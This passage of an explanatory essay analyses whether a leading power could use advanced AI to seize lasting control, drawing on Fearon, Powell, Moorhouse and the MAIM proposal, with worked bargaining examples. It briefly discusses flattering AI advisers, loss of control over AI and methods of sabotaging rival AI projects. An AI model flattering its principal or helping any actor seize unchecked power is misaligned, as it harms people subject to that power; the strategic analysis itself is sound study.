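A leader has to turn its advantage into control before the others catch up, so it needs a fast method. Millidge thinks winning elections or buying up the competition would take too long if rivals were only months behind. A cyberattack on their AI projects would be quicker. It could destroy their systems or introduce small errors that held them back without their noticing. But the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's and good reason to expect an attack.

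Recent evidence on hacking is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Attackers thus have a brief advantage whenever a fix becomes public before everyone installs it. But anyone can download GLM 5.3, so this advantage isn't limited to the leader. Firefox's developers could also shorten the delay.

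If attacking is easy, a leader can more easily disable its rivals in one blow, but a weaker rival can also more easily retaliate. A small nuclear arsenal already lets a much poorer country threaten a superpower. To win against nuclear powers, a leader would have to find and disable nearly all of their weapons before launch, or stop them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman AI could make this possible. If a rival had 100 warheads and the leader could stop each one with 99% probability, at least one would still get through about 63% of the time. A leader that wanted to protect its cities would need a considerably higher success rate.

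Control could also become permanent in space. Millidge expects distant settlements to be easy to defend once they have grown, so conquest between star systems may be rare. But an actor that prevented everyone else from launching ships could claim nearly everything without conquering anyone. It might have to maintain that ban for thousands of years or more.

### Uniting against the leader or joining it

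Even an actor whose lead keeps growing might not win, because several weaker parties can act together. Millidge compares the situation to empire-building strategy games. A player with an early lead over computer opponents usually extends it until they win, but human opponents tend to ally against the leader because they can see that the leader will otherwise win. Games between people often settle into two blocs of about equal strength.

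The lead needed to beat an alliance depends on how many rivals are in it. Suppose three equally strong rivals are each four months behind, and power is proportional to AI capability. The leader is stronger than all three together if capability doubles in less than about two and a half months. Against ten such rivals, capability would have to double in less than about five weeks. These figures assume that the rivals combine their strength perfectly, which alliances never do.

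The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that states usually unite against whichever power threatens them most, but that weak states are more inclined to join the threatening power, especially if they have no useful ally available. For example, suppose a country belongs to an alliance against the leader and would get 30% of the world's resources if the alliance won. The leader offers it 20% to change sides, and losers get nothing.

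At first the alliance has a 60% chance of winning with the country's help and a 40% chance without it. Staying is worth 18% of the resources on average (0.6 × 0.3). Changing sides is worth only 12% (0.6 × 0.2) even if the leader is certain to keep its word, so the country stays.

Then the leader pulls ahead, and the chances fall to 30% and 10%. Staying is now worth 9%, while changing sides is worth up to 18%. The country deserts if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the leader will keep its side of the deal. If it would be content with a tenth of the world's resources, it deserts when it puts that chance above one in three. Each desertion weakens the alliance and gives the next member more reason to leave, so an alliance can fall apart quickly once the leader looks likely to win.

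The kingdom of Qin conquered China even though its six rivals were strong enough together to resist it and sometimes formed alliances to do so. Qin offered some of them separate deals and attacked others. Between 230 and 221 BC it took all six, one after another. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the others fell.

A leader can delay opposition with promises and reassurance. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, other nuclear powers discover a secret superintelligence project, but small concessions placate them until the project succeeds. In another, they insist on real concessions and force the leader into a joint project. The post notes that two years passed between a defector's report of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme and foreign inspections. In a contest where power doubles every few months, a similar delay could leave other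 countries unable to stop the leader.

According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), it isn't at all clear that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, but other governments might still worry that the United States would use one to destroy them. They could therefore form an alliance against a leading country that had no plan to destroy them, or no ability to. To avoid this, the leading country would have to show that it was holding back, at a time when secrecy would be its best protection against sabotage.

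Members of a winning bloc also have reason to fear each other. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same. Repeating this leaves 14 people, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. Forethought thinks this risk would be less of a deterrent to a bloc with a shared ideology, such as an alliance of democracies against dictatorships, because no smaller group within it would have as strong a reason to exclude the rest. It would not deter a single country whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

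### Herd and cousin_it on one ruler or many

Another way to prevent a single winner would be to give powerful AI to a great many people, not just a few governments or companies. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debated whether this would be safer than leaving it with a few. They exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, each strengthening his statement against the other's, and published the results without reaching agreement. Both assumed that AI would obey its owner. They argued about whether shared power would last and how a ruler would behave, and a reader could agree with Herd on one of these questions and with cousin_it on the other.

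Herd thinks widely shared power couldn't last if each person's AI could improve itself or invent weapons. A balance of power depends on the parties knowing roughly what the others can do, and their abilities would keep changing. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he compared this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. Somebody could hide, let their AI build factories and improve itself, and attack when it was ready. The first to attack would probably win, so the most ruthless would have an advantage.

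Everyone else would be safe only if defences worked against every kind of attack. If there were 20 kinds and the defence against each had an independent 95% chance of holding, all 20 would hold only about 36% of the time. Herd therefore thinks safety would require close surveillance of everybody. Whoever ran the surveillance would have the final say, which would defeat the purpose of handing out the AI.

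In reply, cousin_it argues that defences improve along with attacks. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can design the cure, and police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone. Governments with much stronger AI would see preparations for anything larger. Ordinary people would mostly use their own AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful. He concedes that somebody might invent a weapon powerful enough to hold the world to ransom, but says that stronger AI elsewhere might discover it first and prevent its use.

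This reply relies on governments that are much stronger than anyone they police. Herd objects that such governments could use the same strength to crush everybody else. The world cousin_it describes therefore needs something to restrain the strongest governments, perhaps other strong governments. Herd accepts that a few governments with superintelligence could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to coordinate. He finds it fairly plausible that the United States and China could end up in a standoff, with nuclear weapons deterring sabotage.

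Herd argues that widely shared AI is unstable. If he is right, his argument supports having one authority able to stop dangerous projects, but many parties can share control of that authority, so there need not be a single winner. His earlier post mentions surveillance by a loose coalition, with encryption to protect people's privacy. In the debate he says a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and it would be much better if the group answered to the public.

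The two disagree more sharply about how a ruler would behave. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and that fear and competition have made rulers cruel. In his view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need to exploit anyone. Over decades or centuries, honest advice and criticism would tend to make that person better. Herd guesses a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results if one powerful person gains secure control. Considering the people most likely to gain it, he guesses a 1% to 10% chance that the ruler would be cruel enough to make the result horrific. He has no data behind either range and stresses that he is very uncertain.

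cousin_it expects the opposite, based on history. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well because they could hold him to account, while his agents in the Congo worked and starved people to death for rubber. Herd answers that greed for rubber caused this, and that abundance would remove the motive. But cousin_it points out that people whose labour nobody needs can be even worse off, as Native Americans were when settlers wanted their land. He also doubts that a ruler would keep an AI adviser that argued back. Rulers have always liked flatterers, and a flattering AI could lead a ruler to lose touch with reality altogether.

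The leadership experiments partly support Herd, because leaders with a strong dominance motive stopped undermining their groups once their position was safe. But those leaders controlled only a short laboratory task, and in Gidseg's experiment more students were capricious with their power than consistently kind.

One of cousin_it's arguments favours a single ruler over several if power is going to be concentrated anyway. Competing rulers would lose ground by spending resources on ordinary people, so the ones who cared least would tend to win. Herd makes a similar point about competition. But both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI, or that it follow widely shared human values instead of one person's orders.

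A ruler who became kind for the reasons Herd gives could still make a terrible mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer. Herd lists this among the risks. He expects a secure ruler to have plenty of time to correct such errors, but nobody else could make the ruler do it.

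## Why rivals might agree to share before the winner is known

Contenders who fear living under a rival could make a deal while nobody knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China each promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would gain, because each would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. They would need to agree beforehand, because a country that already had superintelligence would have no reason to make the promise.

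The same applies inside a country. Today almost every American might agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggested long before the current race that parties with different values may all do better on average by compromising than by fighting for a prize that only one can win. In March 2026, Fin Moorhouse worked out the mathematics in a paper for Forethought.

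### What the gamble is worth

In Moorhouse's example, two great powers have logarithmic utility. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1, so at even odds the gamble is worth a sure 100 units to each. The paper's appendix extends this to uneven odds. If the leader wins with probability p, its expected utility is 4p, because the base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A sure 10^(4p) units would be just as good, so that is the leader's minimum. The follower's minimum is 10^(4(1 − p)) units. Both sides prefer any split that gives each more than its minimum to the gamble. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their minimums.

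| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Follower's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

If p is the leader's chance of winning, the leader accepts an equal split as long as 4p is no more than the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.7, so p can be as high as 92%. By symmetry, the other side accepts an equal split if the leader's chance is at least 8%. Outside this range, they can still agree on an unequal split. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would demand at least 91% of everything.

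The gamble gets worse with more contenders. Five equally strong powers would each have a 20% chance of winning, which is worth about 6 units, while an equal share would be 2,000 units.

The range depends heavily on how badly the loser does. If the winner left the loser a tenth of the resources, a leader would reject an equal split once its chance of winning exceeded about 73%. Sharing can also benefit parties whose utility isn't logarithmic. Moorhouse shows that parties who dislike risk can gain from pooling resources whenever their fortunes don't rise and fall exactly together.

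### Why waiting makes a deal harder

Moorhouse also shows that the expected surplus shrinks with time, even if one side is already ahead. The argument starts from the fact that rational parties can't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. If both sides thought an 80% chance would probably become 85%, they would already have raised their estimate.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80%, and news next year will change it to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,400 units today. It will be about 9,350 if the chance drops to 70% and 6,020 if it rises to 90%, which averages less than 7,700. The average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same amount toward even.

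If the two sides always divide the surplus equally, only the leader has a reason to wait. It gets about 5,790 units by signing today, but values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,090. The follower gets 4,210 by signing today and values waiting at only 3,760. The two values of waiting add up to 150 less than the 10,000 units available, because both sides dislike not knowing what terms they will get. Both would therefore be better off signing today for 6,100 and 3,900 than waiting.

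An early deal might also be fairer. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who maximise expected utility, and don't know what position they will have in society, would choose the arrangement with the greatest overall welfare. Moorhouse cautiously compares these people to governments before an intelligence explosion, though governments know a good deal about their own strengths and so are only partly ignorant of where they will end up.

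### Bargains with parties that always want more

In this model, a deal between two powers with linear utility creates no surplus for them to divide. But fighting usually destroys something, so a deal that avoids the loss can leave both better off.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when both sides would be better off agreeing on the result in advance. In his example, two parties can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than $30.

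If state A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of cA to A and cB to its rival, measured as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is within the bargaining range, from p − cA to p + cB. If A has an 80% chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, A's share can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The range stays the same width as the odds change, until one side is almost certain to win. Insatiable rivals therefore have less reason to hurry to agree than rivals who dislike risk. They would have reason to hurry if AI were about to make conquest possible with few losses, for instance by letting the leader disable an opponent's weapons without a war.

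A deal is easier if only one of the rivals is insatiable. At even odds in Moorhouse's example, a power with linear utility would want slightly more than 5,000 units, while one with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100, so the insatiable power might get as much as 9,900.

An early agreement could also provide insurance. Moorhouse imagines that Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if space resources go on sale and 10 if they don't, with both outcomes equally likely. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. Bob promises her 30 units if the sale happens, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. Bob's position was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 32 units, and is now worth about 35. Such deals benefit both kinds of people, but they also shift wealth towards those with linear utility.

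Altruists can make similar trades across moral possibilities. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that the stakes are high, meaning resources can do a hundred times more good than usual, while Ben values resources the same in either case. Each will have 50 units in both cases. If Ben gives Ava all his units in the high-stakes case in return for 6 of hers in the ordinary case, her expected impact nearly doubles and he gains slightly. Doubling is about the limit between two equally rich powers, since neither can get more than the other owns.

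None of this gives control-seekers much reason to share. Suppose two parties value a share x of the total at x², so that each further unit matters more than the last. If each had an even chance of winning a fight, each would need about 71% of the total to prefer a deal, and they can't both have that much. They would accept an equal split only if each one's losses from fighting were at least a quarter of the value of total control.

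Fearon assumes that leaders don't prefer risking everything to taking a fair share. He compares someone who does to a compulsive gambler, and thinks few leaders have been that way, with Hitler as a possible exception. He also points out that rivals can take turns or draw lots for something they can't divide, as mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) disputes even Fearon's concession that an indivisible prize can leave rivals with nothing to agree on. In principle, two control-seekers could avoid a war by tossing a coin for the world, but the loser would have to submit while still strong enough to fight.

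### How a shared prize affects the race

A deal about the prize also changes how much risk rivals will take to win it. The first formal model of this problem was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, developers can work faster by neglecting safety, so competition makes a disaster more likely. Knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger. A disaster in the model can't be worse than a total defeat, so racing looks more attractive than it would to someone who fears extinction more than subordination.

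Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that restriction. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. A state that pauses is safe but slower. It can still win, so a "pause" here is closer to a slow and careful programme than to a ban. The choice depends on four variables:

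- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale, on which a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh a lead in capability.

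Different values produce four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause, and in "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, but races if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

By their formulas, two equally capable states competing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in the world of Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning and C is 2, the result is Subversion.

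Reducing the winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues change only what the loser gets, but a sharing agreement also takes something from the winner. The following thresholds for equal states adapt their formulas to include the winner's loss, and use Moorhouse's logarithmic utility for comparison. These calculations are illustrative and don't come from either paper.

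| Agreed division | Type of utility | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Either | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 80% to the winner, 20% to the loser | Linear | C above 0.8 | C above 5.1 |
| 80% to the winner, 20% to the loser | Logarithmic | Always | C above 0.5 |
| Equal shares | Either | Always | Always |

A state that will get the same share whoever wins gains nothing by cutting corners. Guaranteeing the loser even a fifth of the total greatly reduces the incentive to cut corners for states that dislike risk, and reduces it somewhat for insatiable ones. The effect depends on both states believing, while they are still racing, that the winner will hand over the loser's share.

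The model includes only two states, each of which makes one choice as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more players. They also argue that people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These sources are weak evidence of how a head of government would weigh such a disaster against defeat by a rival.

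### Leaders who misjudge the odds or have their own reasons to fight

Moorhouse assumes that the sides agree on who is likely to win. If both parties in Fearon's $100 example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no division could satisfy them both. Disagreement removes the bargaining range when the sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to at least 100% plus the combined cost of fighting as a share of the prize.

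Rivals who strongly dislike risk can be very overconfident about winning and still agree to share. With logarithmic utility, both would accept an equal split even if each believed it had a 90% chance of winning. With square-root utility, they would accept only if each put its chance at about 70% or less. Any overconfidence prevents a deal between insatiable rivals who expect no losses from fighting. Mutual optimism is therefore most likely to prevent a deal between rivals who already have the least to gain from one.

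Rivals could in principle compare their evidence and correct their estimates. Fearon explains that they often don't because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may misrepresent them to get better terms. A government might exaggerate what its unreleased AI can do, or hide a breakthrough that its rival could copy or sabotage.

Leaders may also gain from a victory without suffering the harms of a defeat. Suppose a president values ruling the world at 10, governing one of two equal powers at 4, and a comfortable exile at 2. The president would rather gamble on ruling the world than accept an equal split whenever the chance of winning is above 25%. Citizens with the logarithmic utility in Moorhouse's example would want the equal split unless that chance were above 92%. Fearon considers such conflicts of interest very important in practice but leaves them out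 of his theory, which treats each state as a single decision-maker.

Both powers in Moorhouse's example understand that one of them will take nearly everything if they don't make a deal, but a government that doesn't believe in a decisive strategic advantage has no reason to insure against one. A deal between two powers could also leave everybody else with nothing, as in the three-player game where A and B each take half. The case for insuring against a loss would also support an agreement among many states, but each extra signatory makes the negotiations harder.

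### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Moorhouse worries most about the objection that people would make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. Someone might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting so much, and discover later what they could have done with it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

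Moorhouse suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, and letting courts or a future AI cancel deals that were unwise given what people knew at the time. It would be hard to separate bad judgement from bad luck, since every loser will be tempted to claim that the original terms were a mistake.

He also suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their future claim. Great powers would still get much of the benefit of sharing under a similar limit. Suppose they agree to divide only a tenth of the 10,000 units equally and let the winner keep the rest. The winner gets 9,500 and the loser 500. At even odds, each would value this deal as much as a certain 2,180 units, compared with 100 if they share nothing. A modest promise might therefore be a sensible start, and a future winner would gain less by breaking it than by breaking a larger one.

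### How threats distort the terms

The terms of any bargain depend on what happens if bargaining fails, so each party can improve its position by making failure worse for the other. In Fearon's example, each side can expect $30 from fighting, and dividing the remaining $40 equally gives each $50. If A finds a way to add $20 to B's losses at no cost to itself, B can expect only $10 from fighting. Dividing the remaining $60 equally now gives A $60 and B $40, even though A never carries out the threat. Rivals who expect to negotiate therefore have a reason to build weapons first.

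In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss threats aimed at another party's values. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If Bob gives in, he loses resources he could have used for good. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, he may consider the result worse than if she had never existed. Scrupulous people are at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make such threats.

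Even rare threats could do great harm. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying them out. If bad things count as much as good things, this lowers the value of the future by about 2 percentage points. If bad things count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good people do with the other 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and they doubt that a legal system could reliably separate extortion from ordinary bargaining.

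One argument against a broad coalition that tolerates threats is that more parties with different values means more people to threaten and be threatened. Members could protect themselves by agreeing never to reward threats and by banning the worst ones before anyone makes them.

### A joint AI, or none

One reader of Moorhouse's paper suggested a different agreement, in which the United States and China would build a single superintelligence together and direct it towards what is good. The reader admitted that politicians are nowhere near considering this. Such an AI could also enforce the agreement. But the two governments would share one highest authority instead of dividing resources, so they would have to agree much more closely on what they wanted. Two insatiable governments with different ideals might find it easier to divide the galaxies than to agree on what to do with all of them.

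Another reader replied that countries willing to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. If both sides complied, neither would be pulling ahead, so the pause could also preserve the chance of a sharing agreement, though it wouldn't settle who gets what when development resumes.

### What the United States and China have agreed

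By December 2026 the United States and China had made several agreements about AI, but had announced none that would divide the power or wealth it may bring. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which calls them the "AI Dialogue". Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the governments are negotiating over AI far beyond human ability.

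China and the US also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left their competition over technology unresolved.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but they didn't go into what the word meant. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will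 work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These agreements may reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings, and regular talks could help the two governments form similar estimates of each other's strength. But neither country has promised the other a share if it pulls ahead, and each is still trying to improve its own odds. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In Moorhouse's model, a power that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% before it negotiates can expect about 5,790 units instead of 5,000 if the two sides divide the surplus equally, so a government that intends to share eventually could still have a reason to race now.

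## Whether the leader would keep an agreement to share

Suppose the United States and China promised each other a share while neither knew who would win, and one then pulled far ahead. The promise was a kind of insurance against losing. The leader no longer needs that insurance, and the follower may have no way to make it keep the promise.

### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain why states that understand each other perfectly still go to war. In a two-period example, two states divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. The victor in a war this year would keep both units, less the fraction c that the war destroyed. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p, and a war next year with a lower probability, q.

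Attacking now is worth 2p(1 − c) to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole unit. Next year the rising state will leave it only as much as it could expect from fighting then, which is q(1 − c). So it attacks now if

2p(1 − c) > 1 + q(1 − c).

With p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and c = 0.2, attacking is worth 1.28 units to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1.08, so it attacks.

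The war is a waste. The rising state can expect only 0.32 units from it, and both states would be better off if the declining state took all of this year's unit and 0.4 of next year's, which would give it 1.4 units and leave the rising state with 0.6. But by next year the rising state could expect 0.72 from a fight, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.6. The declining state expects this, so it doesn't believe the rising state's promise to accept that share.

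Neither state in this story is especially greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, not a later attack.

The result also depends on who makes the offers. Fearon lets the rising state make them all, as in the calculation above. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining state makes them. The declining state could then get 0.28 next year, because the rising state would accept the other 0.72 rather than fight. Waiting would be worth 1.28, the same as attacking, and any further drop in q would make attacking worth more than waiting.

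Powell shows that bargains break down when power shifts too much between one round and the next, relative to what war would destroy. Suppose patient states bargain over many rounds and war would destroy a fraction d of everything. The declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the drop has to exceed 25 percentage points. If AI reduced the destruction from conquest to a twentieth, a drop of just over 5 points would be enough.

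A slower decline avoids the war, but the agreement still doesn't last. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by a few points each round, it never has enough reason to fight. It accepts slightly worse terms each time until it has almost nothing.

Large advantages from striking first cause a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Suppose each of two states would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if its rival did, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. Each would then need at least 60% of the prize to hold back, and they can't both have that much.

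The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Such fears have some historical support. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. He doubts that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength caused the war in 1914 by itself, because they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

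### Whether a satisfied leader would keep its word

The problem can be solved if the rising state has satiable preferences. If it wants no more than half of next year's unit, for example, waiting is worth up to 1.5 units to the declining state, which then has no reason to attack.

The declining state must also believe this. If it thinks the rising state may be insatiable, it must weigh the 1.5 units against the 1.08 it would get from an insatiable rival. With the numbers above, it waits only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to be satiable.

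A declining state can have a stronger reason to attack if its preferences are satiable than if it always wants more. Suppose it wants 0.3 units each year and has no use for more. Offering it all of this year's unit no longer makes up for next year's loss, unless it can store the surplus where a stronger neighbour can't take it. Attacking gives it an 80% chance of having enough in both years. If it waits, it has enough this year but only the equivalent of a 10% chance of having enough next year.

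Preferences that are only nearly satiable may not restrain the leader either. Even a power with the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example would break an equal split once it was nearly certain of winning, as it would be with a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would keep its word only if it gained practically nothing from the other half or had scruples about taking it.

Even that leader might act out of fear. A leader that is 99% sure it would win today, but only 95% sure that its rival will never overtake it and break the deal, would be safer seizing control. The temptation is strongest when a lead is large but may not last, because a leader that expected to stay ahead forever would have less to fear from sharing.

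The leader's successors may also want more than it does. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal to Panama, which had no means of forcing it to, and completed the transfer in 1999. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take the canal back. An agreement about the resources of space would have to survive many changes of leader, or a single leader who never left office and whose wants might grow.

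### Handing over power instead of promises

A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away part of its new strength. In the two-period case, the declining state has no reason to attack if its chance of winning a war next year stays at 35% or higher. The rising state would hand over enough weapons or territory to keep that chance at 35%, because doing so would leave it with 0.72 units instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

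With AI, the equivalent might be copies of the leader's best models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to put a model on another country's chips so that the recipient could use it privately and the giver couldn't take it back. The recipient also couldn't copy the model elsewhere or remove its safeguards. Such a transfer protects the follower much better than a promise to share the profits later. But the leader would have to repeat it with every new generation of models, and could stop at any time.

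Ukraine made the opposite exchange in 1994, when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons that were on its territory but not fully under its control. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Growing in step

Rivals could agree to grow at the same rate and punish small breaches as they occur, instead of relying on one large promise. Forethought compares this to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, under which each side used satellites and inspections to check the other's compliance.

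Suppose the deal is worth 50 to each side in every round. A side that commits a small breach would get 60 in that round, but retaliation would then cut its share to 30 in every later round. Because it would lose 20 in each of those rounds after a single gain of 10, it complies unless it cares very little about the future. If one breach could win the whole contest, nobody would be left to retaliate. Fearon makes the same point about the gunslingers, who can't learn to cooperate through repetition because the first one to be cheated dies.

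Growing in step therefore works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single breach is decisive. Rapid progress makes both conditions harder to meet. If one side cheats and doubles its capability every two months while the other keeps to the limit, inspections every six months would let the cheater become eight times as capable before anyone noticed. Forethought worries that a state could build up the key technologies in secret.

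The sides also have to agree on the proportions and keep agreeing on them. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Battleships are easy to count, but Japan came to resent its smaller share. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the agreement, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Keeping a balance uses resources for as long as it lasts. Powell points out that states may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence would take more than a war would destroy. For example, if a war between two equal states would destroy a fifth of everything and leave the winner with no need for arms, each would do better by fighting once arms took more than a fifth of its income.

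### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can already stop one another from gaining a decisive lead. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War.

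A rival could begin by spying on the project, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil the training of new models. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the centres themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues think that defending against all this is impractical. No defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, leaving plenty of time for sabotage.

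"Superintelligence Strategy" calls MAIM the default because it needs no treaty, but says that states would have to work to keep it stable. It recommends that each state make clear in advance how it would respond to particular provocations, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that states build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and agree not to fortify their projects. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied this last idea to nuclear weapons by limiting missile defences so that each side remained open to retaliation.

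MAIM does not depend on the leader's goodwill, because it aims to prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to break a deal safely. But sabotage mostly causes delay. Suppose a rival detects 80% of bids for dominance and stops 80% of those it detects. A single bid then succeeds 36% of the time. If failure leaves the state no worse off than before, it can try again, and at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 74% of the time. Deterring a determined state therefore requires threatening something beyond the AI project itself, so that failure leaves the state worse off.

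*Against racing to AGI* also expects deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. It adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff shows why timing matters so much. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considering a nuclear first strike has a chance π of disarming its enemy. Otherwise it suffers retaliation that does damage D. The strike itself costs I, so it is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

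[I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If the chance of disarming the enemy is 10% and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage for a first strike to be worthwhile. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, nobody can strike back after a rival has deployed its system, and a state can't reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, so fear of a worse disaster doesn't make anyone more cautious. MAIM is meant to restore deterrence by having rivals retaliate before the system is ready, so it depends on them recognising a decisive project in time.

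### Verification through hardware

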